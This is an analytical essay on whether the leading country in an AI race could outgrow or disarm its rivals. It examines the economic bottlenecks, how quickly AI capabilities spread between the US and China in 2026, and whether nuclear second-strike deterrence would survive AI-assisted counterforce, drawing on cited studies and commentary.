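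The standard reply is that these limits apply when humans do the building, testing and reorganising. AI that is better than people at everything could design the factory, direct the robots that assemble it, run most of the tests in simulation and replace the slow organisation with a new one made of AIs. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. They think that after finding a bottleneck, the next step is to ask whether someone can ease it, for example by testing more drugs on computers. They disagree with people who expect an explosion mainly about how long this takes. The timing matters a great deal in a race, because the leader has to get through the bottlenecks before its lead runs out. If the leader needs eight years to rebuild its industry and the follower is one year behind in AI, both will be rebuilding for most of that time.

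### Outgrowing the rest of the world

If AI does remove the bottlenecks, a country might gain a decisive advantage without fighting anyone. In the Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could grow until its economy was far larger than all the others combined. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop this, and he calls the essay speculative.

The argument is that growth today is limited because a country can turn its income into more machines but not quickly into more workers. With AI and robots, it could quickly add labour too, so more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, as in the second equation above, and the biggest economy would pull further ahead. Davidson considers several objections.

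Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. If the United States has 25% of world output and tries to grow alone, the countries producing the other 75% can trade with each other and outgrow it. The leader, or its bloc, therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise a country's share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This works if the factor of eight applies to the ratio between the United States and everyone else, so that 1 to 3 becomes 8 to 3. He says China could also pass 50% if it led, especially if very advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. The same calculation would take China from roughly 17% today to about 62%.

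The United States and its allies start from a stronger position, though. According to the essay, they already produce more than half of world output. An autocracy with a lead in AI would have to overtake them before they united against it, while they would only have to remain allied.

A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs, and chips in particular depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson accepts cutting off trade would be expensive and supposes it might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss. The leader could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get trade deals that preserved its lead.

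Davidson takes the third objection, diffusion, much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and the leader's own companies would want to sell abroad. If American firms had the best AI, they would profit from using it in German factories with German workers, and the robots made there would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so, or that many Americans would want to shut out other democracies. A small group that had seized power would find it easier to block the sales.

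Both considerations look less reassuring when the leader is an autocracy. Its ruler can forbid exports without risking defeat in an election. If the autocracy is China, it already has a large share of the world's factories, so it would have less reason to send its best AI abroad to gain access to more. It would still want foreign money and materials, and its companies would still want foreign customers, so some diffusion seems likely.

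A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks Davidson gives diffusion too much weight, because once AIs do all the research, no human employees are left to leak secrets or spy. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. A small nation would struggle to meet those conditions, because other countries would have reason to attack or embargo it if they expected it to make them irrelevant.

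Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion, but he is unsure whether any country would. He also thinks its lead might not last, because technology presumably has limits. A leader with 90% of world output would eventually reach them and stop growing, while the others would keep growing and catch up.

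To make its lead permanent, a country would have to use its time ahead to take something that others could not get later, and the essay suggests space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its share of resources even after everyone else had the same technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly all of the solar system or only about 60%, since the others would have strong reason to object.

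## How quickly rivals catch up

Davidson's most serious objection was diffusion, which concerns premise 2, that rivals can neither catch up with the leader nor deter it. Nearly all the evidence comes from China catching up with the United States, so it is weaker evidence about democracies catching up with an autocracy.

### How AI spreads

Published research is the easiest way for rivals to learn each other's methods. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. American companies now publish much less. Fudan University, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code or the size of their models. Chinese companies have been more open. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes the design of Moonshot's July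 model, which American engineers can study as easily as Chinese engineers can.

When a model is open-weight, a rival can download it already trained and train it further. Moonshot put its newest model online in November, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The best American models are closed, so open releases at the frontier mostly give everyone else access to Chinese AI.

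Distillation works on closed models too, since the follower needs only their answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves the companies from building their own supply of training data.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from new architecture. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though American companies had since strengthened their defences. This is weak evidence against the accusation of distillation. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the new model is K3 with further training, and Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before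 the defences were strengthened.

People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 and rebuilt its textile machines there, largely from memory.

Theft can be even quicker. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A thief gets the model's abilities at once, but still needs chips to run it and people (or AI) to improve it.

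Finally, a country can get hold of the leader's chips. Anthropic notes that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

### The gap in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index and uses it to compare Chinese and American models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight and closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' hacking ability, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude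 Mythos 5* (2026). The table also includes two less formal estimates, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects and from Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
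| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and closed models, July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Most of these estimates put the lag at four to eight months. It has probably shrunk since 2025, when AISI put it at six to ten months for hacking. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three simulated computer networks as a Claude model from June.

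The gap between Chinese and American AI models depends a lot on the task. Some people thought Kimi K3 had all but closed it. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* puts the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline and quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that "China has caught up in frontier AI". K3 came first in a ranking of website code, but The Decoder reported that it solved only about 39% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American institutes, found K3 well below the newest American models at hacking.

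The measured gap also depends on when the models are compared. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model came out on 23 October, it scored 55 on the index of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, while the best American model scored 58. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November, and by 4 December the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting smooth lines to both countries' scores, because counting from one release to the next can make the lag look too long or too short.

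All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. In December, Anthropic published scores for models it has not released. On its own version of Epoch's index, its best internal model from November scored 186.3 and its best public model 179.4, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, the internal model is roughly six months ahead. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so we can't simply add six months to the gap.

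### Chips and algorithms

China stays this close with far fewer chips of its own. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The Huawei percentages compare only the two companies' own production, so they leave out Google's and Amazon's chips, as well as the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

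Having fewer chips may matter less for training a single model than people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

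That is a lot of arithmetic, but it doesn't require an impossible number of chips. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as an Nvidia H100 from 2022 plausibly could, 30,000 of them could finish the job in about three months. If we guess $40,000 per chip, the servers in the Supermicro case would have held about 60,000 chips. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the very best could have taken more computation.

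Chips are still important for finding the algorithms in the first place. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two countries have equal labour, the one with 11 times as much compute progresses about 2.9 times as fast. The real difference could be larger, because a country with more chips can also run more AI researchers, which adds to its labour.

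The equation describes discovery, and a follower can skip much of that work by copying. But it may not get the full benefit, because many algorithms work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. A country with few chips could steal such a method and gain much less from it than the country that invented it.

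### If an autocracy led

If China were ahead, the democracies would have more private capital with which to catch up. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though this omits the Chinese government's spending. The democracies also have excellent researchers, and if a Chinese algorithm leaked, American companies could run it on far more chips than its inventors had.

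How quickly the democracies could catch up would depend on why China got ahead. If its researchers had found a better algorithm, the democracies could probably catch up fast once they learned what it was. If China had more chips, or the democracies had lost their own chip supply, they would have lost their best means of catching up. Today's compute figures reflect China being behind, and some of the ways it could take the lead would make them obsolete.

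Less knowledge would probably also leak to rivals from a Chinese leader than from an American one. The Chinese government could forbid companies to publish, require them to keep their models closed, and stop researchers from leaving. The retreat from open release that Anthropic reports may be an early sign of this. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, which is a counterexample, but a company in second place has a commercial reason to give models away, because free models attract users who would otherwise pay for a better one. That reason weakens once the company's own model is the best.

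The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89%, so it helps the country less than it used to. Distillation would still be possible if China sold access to its models abroad, as it would have to do to make other countries depend on them. But China could sell last year's model and keep the current one for itself, so anyone distilling what it sold would always be copying an old model.

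If China led through secrecy alone, democracies would have to rely on theft and independent discovery. Western intelligence agencies are good at stealing secrets, and researchers know where to look once they know that something is possible. I expect democracies would still catch up, though more slowly than China does now, because they could afford to try many approaches at once.

### Overtaking from behind

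Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. An autocracy that is behind, as China is now, would need some further advantage to take the lead.

If AI does most AI research, a rival that stole a model would acquire a research workforce along with the product. With fewer chips than the leader, the rival would run fewer copies and probably fall behind again. It would do better if the leader had paused development to work on safety. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei has delayed training Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to work on protecting the company's models from theft.

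A crisis over Taiwan would help China catch up by slowing the United States down. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a blockade or invasion could stop the supply. China would suffer less because it already has trouble buying the best chips. But it would not get ahead quickly. American data centres would keep the chips they have, and at its 2026 rate Huawei would need 25 years to make as much computing power as Nvidia makes in one. China would also lose any Taiwanese-made chips it now smuggles or rents. It would take the lead only if the crisis lasted for years or also destroyed data centres.

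A more ordinary way to catch up is to adopt the technology faster. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. In his account, the country that gains most from technologies such as electricity and computing, which eventually change how most industries work, is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to put them to use everywhere. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely and became the stronger economy. Japan later did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

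On this theory, China could win with the second-best models if its companies and army used them more. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so the theory does not obviously favour Beijing. The theory also implies that no one is likely to win suddenly and permanently, because adoption took decades in the cases he studied.

The pattern may not hold for AI, for two reasons. First, factories needed engineers to install electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of its own installation, so a shortage of trained people would matter less. Second, Ding explains which country becomes the leading economy, not which could disarm a rival, and an army could use a hacking model before the whole economy has adopted AI.

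China's position looks strongest in industrial automation. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure. If AI becomes good at running factories, a country with more factories and electricity can use each improvement in AI to produce more goods, including drones and eventually chips. China could then lead in military production even if its models were several months behind. Its weak point is again chips, because robots that run on advanced AI need large numbers of them.

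### Arriving too late

Catching up in six months is no use to a country that has already lost in the fourth. Let L be the follower's lag, and W the time the leader needs to turn its new AI into a lasting victory. Catching up protects the follower only if

L < W

The estimates above put L at roughly four to eight months. Nobody has measured W, but it could be short if AI progress keeps accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that self-improving AI will take off like this. Even on Cotra's extrapolation, the follower would reach superintelligence some months after the leader, unless the leader had used those months to stop it.

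How long a leader needs to make its advantage permanent depends on what it has to do. Six months is probably too short to build an overwhelming army of drones, but hacking a rival could take only days. The rival can usually repair its computers, though, so an attack would have to cripple its nuclear forces or its AI programme to have a permanent effect. The objection that a short lead could be enough is therefore convincing for a fast attack with lasting effects, but fairly weak for a slow build-up.

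A small example from 2026 shows how much a few months can matter. In April, Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview, before anyone could download a comparable model. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes remain useful now that others have caught up. A hostile government with the same head start might have broken into foreign networks and still had access when its rivals' models became just as good.

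The lag, L, could also be longer when it matters most. Rivals can download, distil or read about only what the leader releases, and a government that expected a decisive advantage would have strong reason to release nothing. The lag of four to eight months comes from a period when the leading companies sold access to their models to almost anyone who would pay.

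## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the losing side

A country that catches up too late can still avoid conquest through deterrence, the other half of premise 2, if it is able to destroy the winner's cities. This requires second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack, because weapons that an enemy could wipe out in a surprise attack would deter nobody. As long as the losing side has that capability, attacking it first is close to suicide, however good the attacker's AI is.

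A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs* whether AI would make such strikes work, and they went through the problem at length in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They see three ways to defeat a second strike:

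- destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike"
- disable the networks through which leaders order a launch
- intercept the missiles that survive

They expect all three to remain very hard, though they make a possible exception for extremely fast AI progress. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is much less confident. Pimpale thinks the cost of the hardware needed to stop a second strike has protected second strikes more than physical limits have, and that AI could make this hardware cheap.

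### The certainty an attacker needs

Suppose the enemy has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. Its chance of getting all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the enemy has 100 missiles on trucks instead, and the attacker has a 99% chance against each, its chance of getting them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Against an enemy with both, the chance of complete success is about 22%. To be 99% sure of sinking all ten submarines, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of sinking each one. Missing even one matters because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure.

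The attacker's odds improve quickly if it can cope with a few surviving launchers, either because it can shoot down their missiles or because its ruler is willing to lose some cities.

| Targets | None survives | At most one survives | At most three survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines, 95% each | 60% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 launchers, 99% each | 37% | 74% | 98% |

All of this assumes that the attacker's failures are independent of one another. A breakthrough in sensing could make that assumption false. If a new sensor either reveals every submarine or doesn't work at all, and the attacker is 95% sure that it works, the chance of finding all ten is 95%.

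The attacker misses half a submarine on average in both cases, but with the new sensor that average comes from a 5% chance that the entire fleet survives and fires. Winter-Levy and Lalwani return several times to the problem that nobody can rehearse a splendid first strike. An attacker could test the sensor on its own submarines, or on foreign ones in peacetime, and still not know how well it would perform against decoys that the enemy was saving for a war.

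### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. They can stay underwater for months, anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that look for traces of a wake. Pimpale thinks a large enough constellation of satellites could expose submarines at scale, and drones could then follow them. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, looked at quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) improves detection, and only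 modestly. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Sanchez deserves more weight on known sensors because that study focuses on this question, whereas Pimpale covers all of nuclear strategy and calls the result a qualitative analysis. "The coming decades" is less reassuring if AI compresses decades of research into a few years, but better AI does not make seawater transparent to radar. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) agrees that physics keeps the seas far from transparent, "for now".

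Others expect much faster change. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. The comparison is less ominous than it sounds, because air forces used jamming and stealth to keep operating despite radar.

China wants to challenge American submarines but does not yet have the capacity, according to *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), a political scientist's testimony to a congressional commission. It describes a planned network of seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI layer that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Most of the network is still in research and prototyping. It would work best close to China, in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. American attack submarines would have to go there in a war over Taiwan, but missile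 submarines would not, because their missiles can fly more than 7,000 kilometres.

A navy can also counter detection by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that AI would help the side hiding submarines as well as the side looking for them, for instance by operating drones that imitate a missile submarine. It expects any lead to be short-lived and hard to measure while it lasts.

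The US Navy had such a lead from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, its tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike.

### Trucks and silos

Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks, which hide under nets and bridges and move at night or under cloud. These trucks are much easier to search for than submarines. Satellites can already photograph vehicles of that size, and AI can go through the pictures far faster than people can. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require frontier AI. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a country could cover remote roads with mesh and fabric tunnels in weeks or months.

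An attacker knows where missile silos are, but needs almost a direct hit on each, and the owner may fire the missiles before the attack lands. This policy, called launch on warning, depends on leaders having enough time to act. Pimpale argues that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, while leaders would want at least fifteen to assess the warning and decide.

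Chinese officers have the same worry about American AI. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one, two researchers at Beijing's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Such studies show that possible targets take the danger seriously, although military researchers everywhere have reasons to describe their opponents as formidable.

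### Orders to launch

An attacker might block the order to fire the missiles instead of destroying them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think hacking is the most plausible way for AI to do this, and also the hardest to assess from outside. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, which use different software and frequencies, and some of them are analogue. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war, and tests on a copy are reliable only if the attacker knows the original well enough to reproduce it accurately.

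Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister can tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on launch authority if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

A hack could still give the attacker an extra hour. That would matter a great deal in a counterforce strike, because the attacker would have time to find the missile trucks it had missed.

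### Pimpale's cost argument

A perfect strike on all these targets looks out of reach for now, so missile defence would have to stop the surviving warheads, which it could not do today. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at every warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, a tenth of the number one submarine can carry, with roughly a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

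Pimpale explains this weakness with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each extra dollar the other spends on weapons. If another missile costs the losing side $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs the attacker $10 million, the attacker must spend ten times as much, so the losing side can always afford to restore its deterrent. But if AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the losing side, which lacks the AI, still pays $1 million for a missile, the attacker spends only a tenth as much and the losing side runs out of money first.

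The reason to expect such savings is that aerospace companies spend most of their money on intellectual work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending, and administration takes about another fifth. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. Pimpale expects these savings even if robots don't improve.

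Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and neither side would have the advantage. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. If research and administration at the two rocket companies cost nothing, their products would still cost 31 to 51% as much as they do now, which is only two or three times cheaper. The rest of the savings would have to come from production, through cheaper parts, larger volumes and AI doing the office work in factories.

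Assuming one interceptor per missile is also optimistic. At a 55% hit rate, the attacker needs six interceptors to be about 99% sure of stopping a single warhead. At $100,000 each, they cost $600,000, still less than the missile. But if the missile carries eight warheads and has already released them, the attacker needs 48 interceptors, costing $4.8 million, and the cost ratio again favours the victim. Decoys would increase the number of interceptors needed.

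The attacker would therefore want to hit the missile in the first few minutes, while its engine is burning and the warheads are still on board. That requires interceptors in orbit, and most of them will be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missile takes off. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean missile. Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000, at a cost of $20 billion. By the essay's figure, it could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place.

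An American missile submarine carries about 20 missiles, so the constellation could stop those from one or two surviving submarines. But according to the essay, stopping modern missiles with a faster boost would require many times more interceptors. If "many" means five, the constellation could stop only 12 missiles, and some of a single submarine's missiles would get through.

Such a system would only have to stop what is left after a first strike, which is why the right-hand columns of the table matter. Pimpale doesn't claim that it could stop an intact arsenal. An attacker with a 60% chance of sinking all the enemy's submarines and a defence that can handle one survivor has a 91% chance of success. Few sane rulers would accept a 9% chance of failure in peacetime, but some might in a crisis if they thought the enemy was about to strike.

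### How long the losing side has to respond

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on how fast AI turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened country adapts. For eighty years, each new way to find nuclear weapons has led to new ways to hide them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect this to continue, because the defender only has to make the attacker doubt that it would succeed. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI can counter each new defense faster than the defender can develop another.

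Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years from gaining a sufficient AI lead to being ready to strike, and three to five years to build the missile defences. These are the best available guesses at W, the time a leader needs to turn its AI into a lasting victory, by this route. Both are much longer than China's current lag of four to eight months. With a lag that short, the follower would have the same cheap engineering long before the leader's interceptors were ready. Pimpale's scenario therefore needs either a far bigger lead than anyone has today, which Pimpale expects secrecy and self-improving AI to create, or a leader with so much more industry that equal AI would not help the follower. The second is more plausible if the leader is China.

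The attacker also has to choose between secrecy and missile defence. It can keep better analysis of satellite pictures secret, because it only means running new software on existing data. Winter-Levy suggests that such analysis could open a window of vulnerability that the victim never notices. But nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, so building defences first would give the enemy years of warning. An attacker that relies on secret tracking alone would have little to stop the weapons that survive its first strike, so that strike would have to be almost perfect.

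Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very fast AI progress. If AI went from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, a threatened country might have no time to respond. They still expect some limits to hold. Armies take time to test and adopt new systems, and a president would have reason to doubt that an AI had found every Chinese warhead. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to disarm the Soviet Union. An autocrat has fewer people to persuade, so this part of the argument is weaker if an autocracy wins the race.

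Slow procurement is a problem for the defender too. Work on the first of America's new missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that the United States could patch its deterrent quickly enough, and would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery defeats them all. In the earlier calculation, this would make the attacker's failures more independent. They acknowledge that this approach could start an arms race.

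Experts have given this warning too early before. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars wrote in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the claim seventeen years later. No nuclear power has tried to disarm another in that time. This is some evidence that the practical obstacles to doing so are larger than they appear in theory, but all of it comes from a period without very capable AI.

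A losing side that fears for its deterrent can do a lot of harm by trying to protect it. It could fire on less certain warnings, let junior officers launch, or build an automatic launch system like Perimeter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automatic launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the mere impression that an enemy can find the weapons might undermine deterrence. There is also little diplomacy to slow such moves. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February, and that Washington has not engaged constructively with Moscow or Beijing on nuclear arms since. In the years before a decisive strike became possible, the losing side might therefore face a higher risk of accidental nuclear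 war than of permanent foreign rule.

### An autocracy facing three nuclear democracies

Most of this literature is about whether the United States could disarm China. The opposite case, in which China tries to disarm the United States, differs in several ways that mostly favor the democracies.

Stanciuc reports a count of about 620 Chinese warheads. The United States has deployed roughly 1,800 warheads and has about 400 missiles in silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 800, more than China has today. Forecasts put China at about 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would leave 200 for submarine ports, bomber bases and submarines in the open ocean. Better accuracy might allow one warhead per silo, and a country with a large lead in AI and industry could build more warheads, but other countries would probably notice the buildup. Russia has enough warheads but hardly any AI industry,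 so it could attempt such an attack only with Chinese help.

American submarines sail straight into the Atlantic and Pacific, without passing through narrow exits like those that trapped Soviet submarines. Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea. Together with the American submarines on patrol, that makes about a dozen targets, slightly more than the ten in the example. An attacker would also have to disarm all three countries within the same hour, or trust that Britain and France would not retaliate for an attack on the United States. Pimpale thinks it is very unclear whether they would, but an attacker cannot count on them not to.

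The democracies have weaknesses too. The United States has no missiles on trucks because voters would not accept them on the roads, so it would have to build a new kind of force before it could use the cheapest countermeasures. Almost all the American nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack are on submarines, which a single breakthrough in sensing could expose, and Britain has no nuclear weapons outside its submarines. If the United States stayed out, an attacker with a 95% chance of sinking each submarine would have about a 90% chance of sinking both one British and one French boat.

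An autocrat might also need less certainty than a president before attacking. Academics usually hold that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favored damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as vastly better than losing twenty. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in an author's comment, that an authoritarian state would have fewer qualms about such sacrifices, and that any state might care less about its civilians once machines did their work. This is plausible, and Mao talked calmly about losing half of humanity, though he never tested the idea. But autocrats also tend to live in the capital and to fear losing power in the chaos after a war.

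Allies without nuclear weapons are in a much worse position. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia rely on an American promise to fight for them, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and Taiwan has no formal promise. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris, and France went on to build its own nuclear force. An autocracy with a large AI lead would make that question harder, because if it could win every conventional war, the United States would have to choose between nuclear escalation and giving way. Some of these allies could build their own nuclear weapons, but they would be vulnerable while doing so.

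### What deterrence cannot prevent

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that what nuclear weapons would still protect depends on which threats are believable. A nuclear threat is believable when a country's survival is at stake, so it probably still protects American territory from invasion. It is not believable in a dispute over the South China Sea, just as the United States could not credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons to keep Russia out of Ukraine. They conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could still defend itself but could no longer police the world.

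Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on each side's willingness to risk nuclear war. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had very little success in making it do anything it strongly opposes. Forced regime change is similar to conquest because in both cases a government about to fall has little left to lose by threatening nuclear war.

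Many lesser harms fall below that line. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because its companies depend on foreign AI, because hackers have got into its power grid, or because a foreign state is buying influence over its politicians and newspapers. The leader could do all of these at once and keep each one small. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this salami-slicing, in which the leader demands one concession at a time, each too minor to justify a nuclear war, until its rival has little left to bargain with.

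The risk for the leader is that it cannot know which encroachment would provoke nuclear retaliation. Threats can turn out to be bluffs. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Russia had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. But when Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, no such response came. Another government might use nuclear weapons over a smaller provocation, and an autocracy that encroached dozens of times would have to guess right every time.

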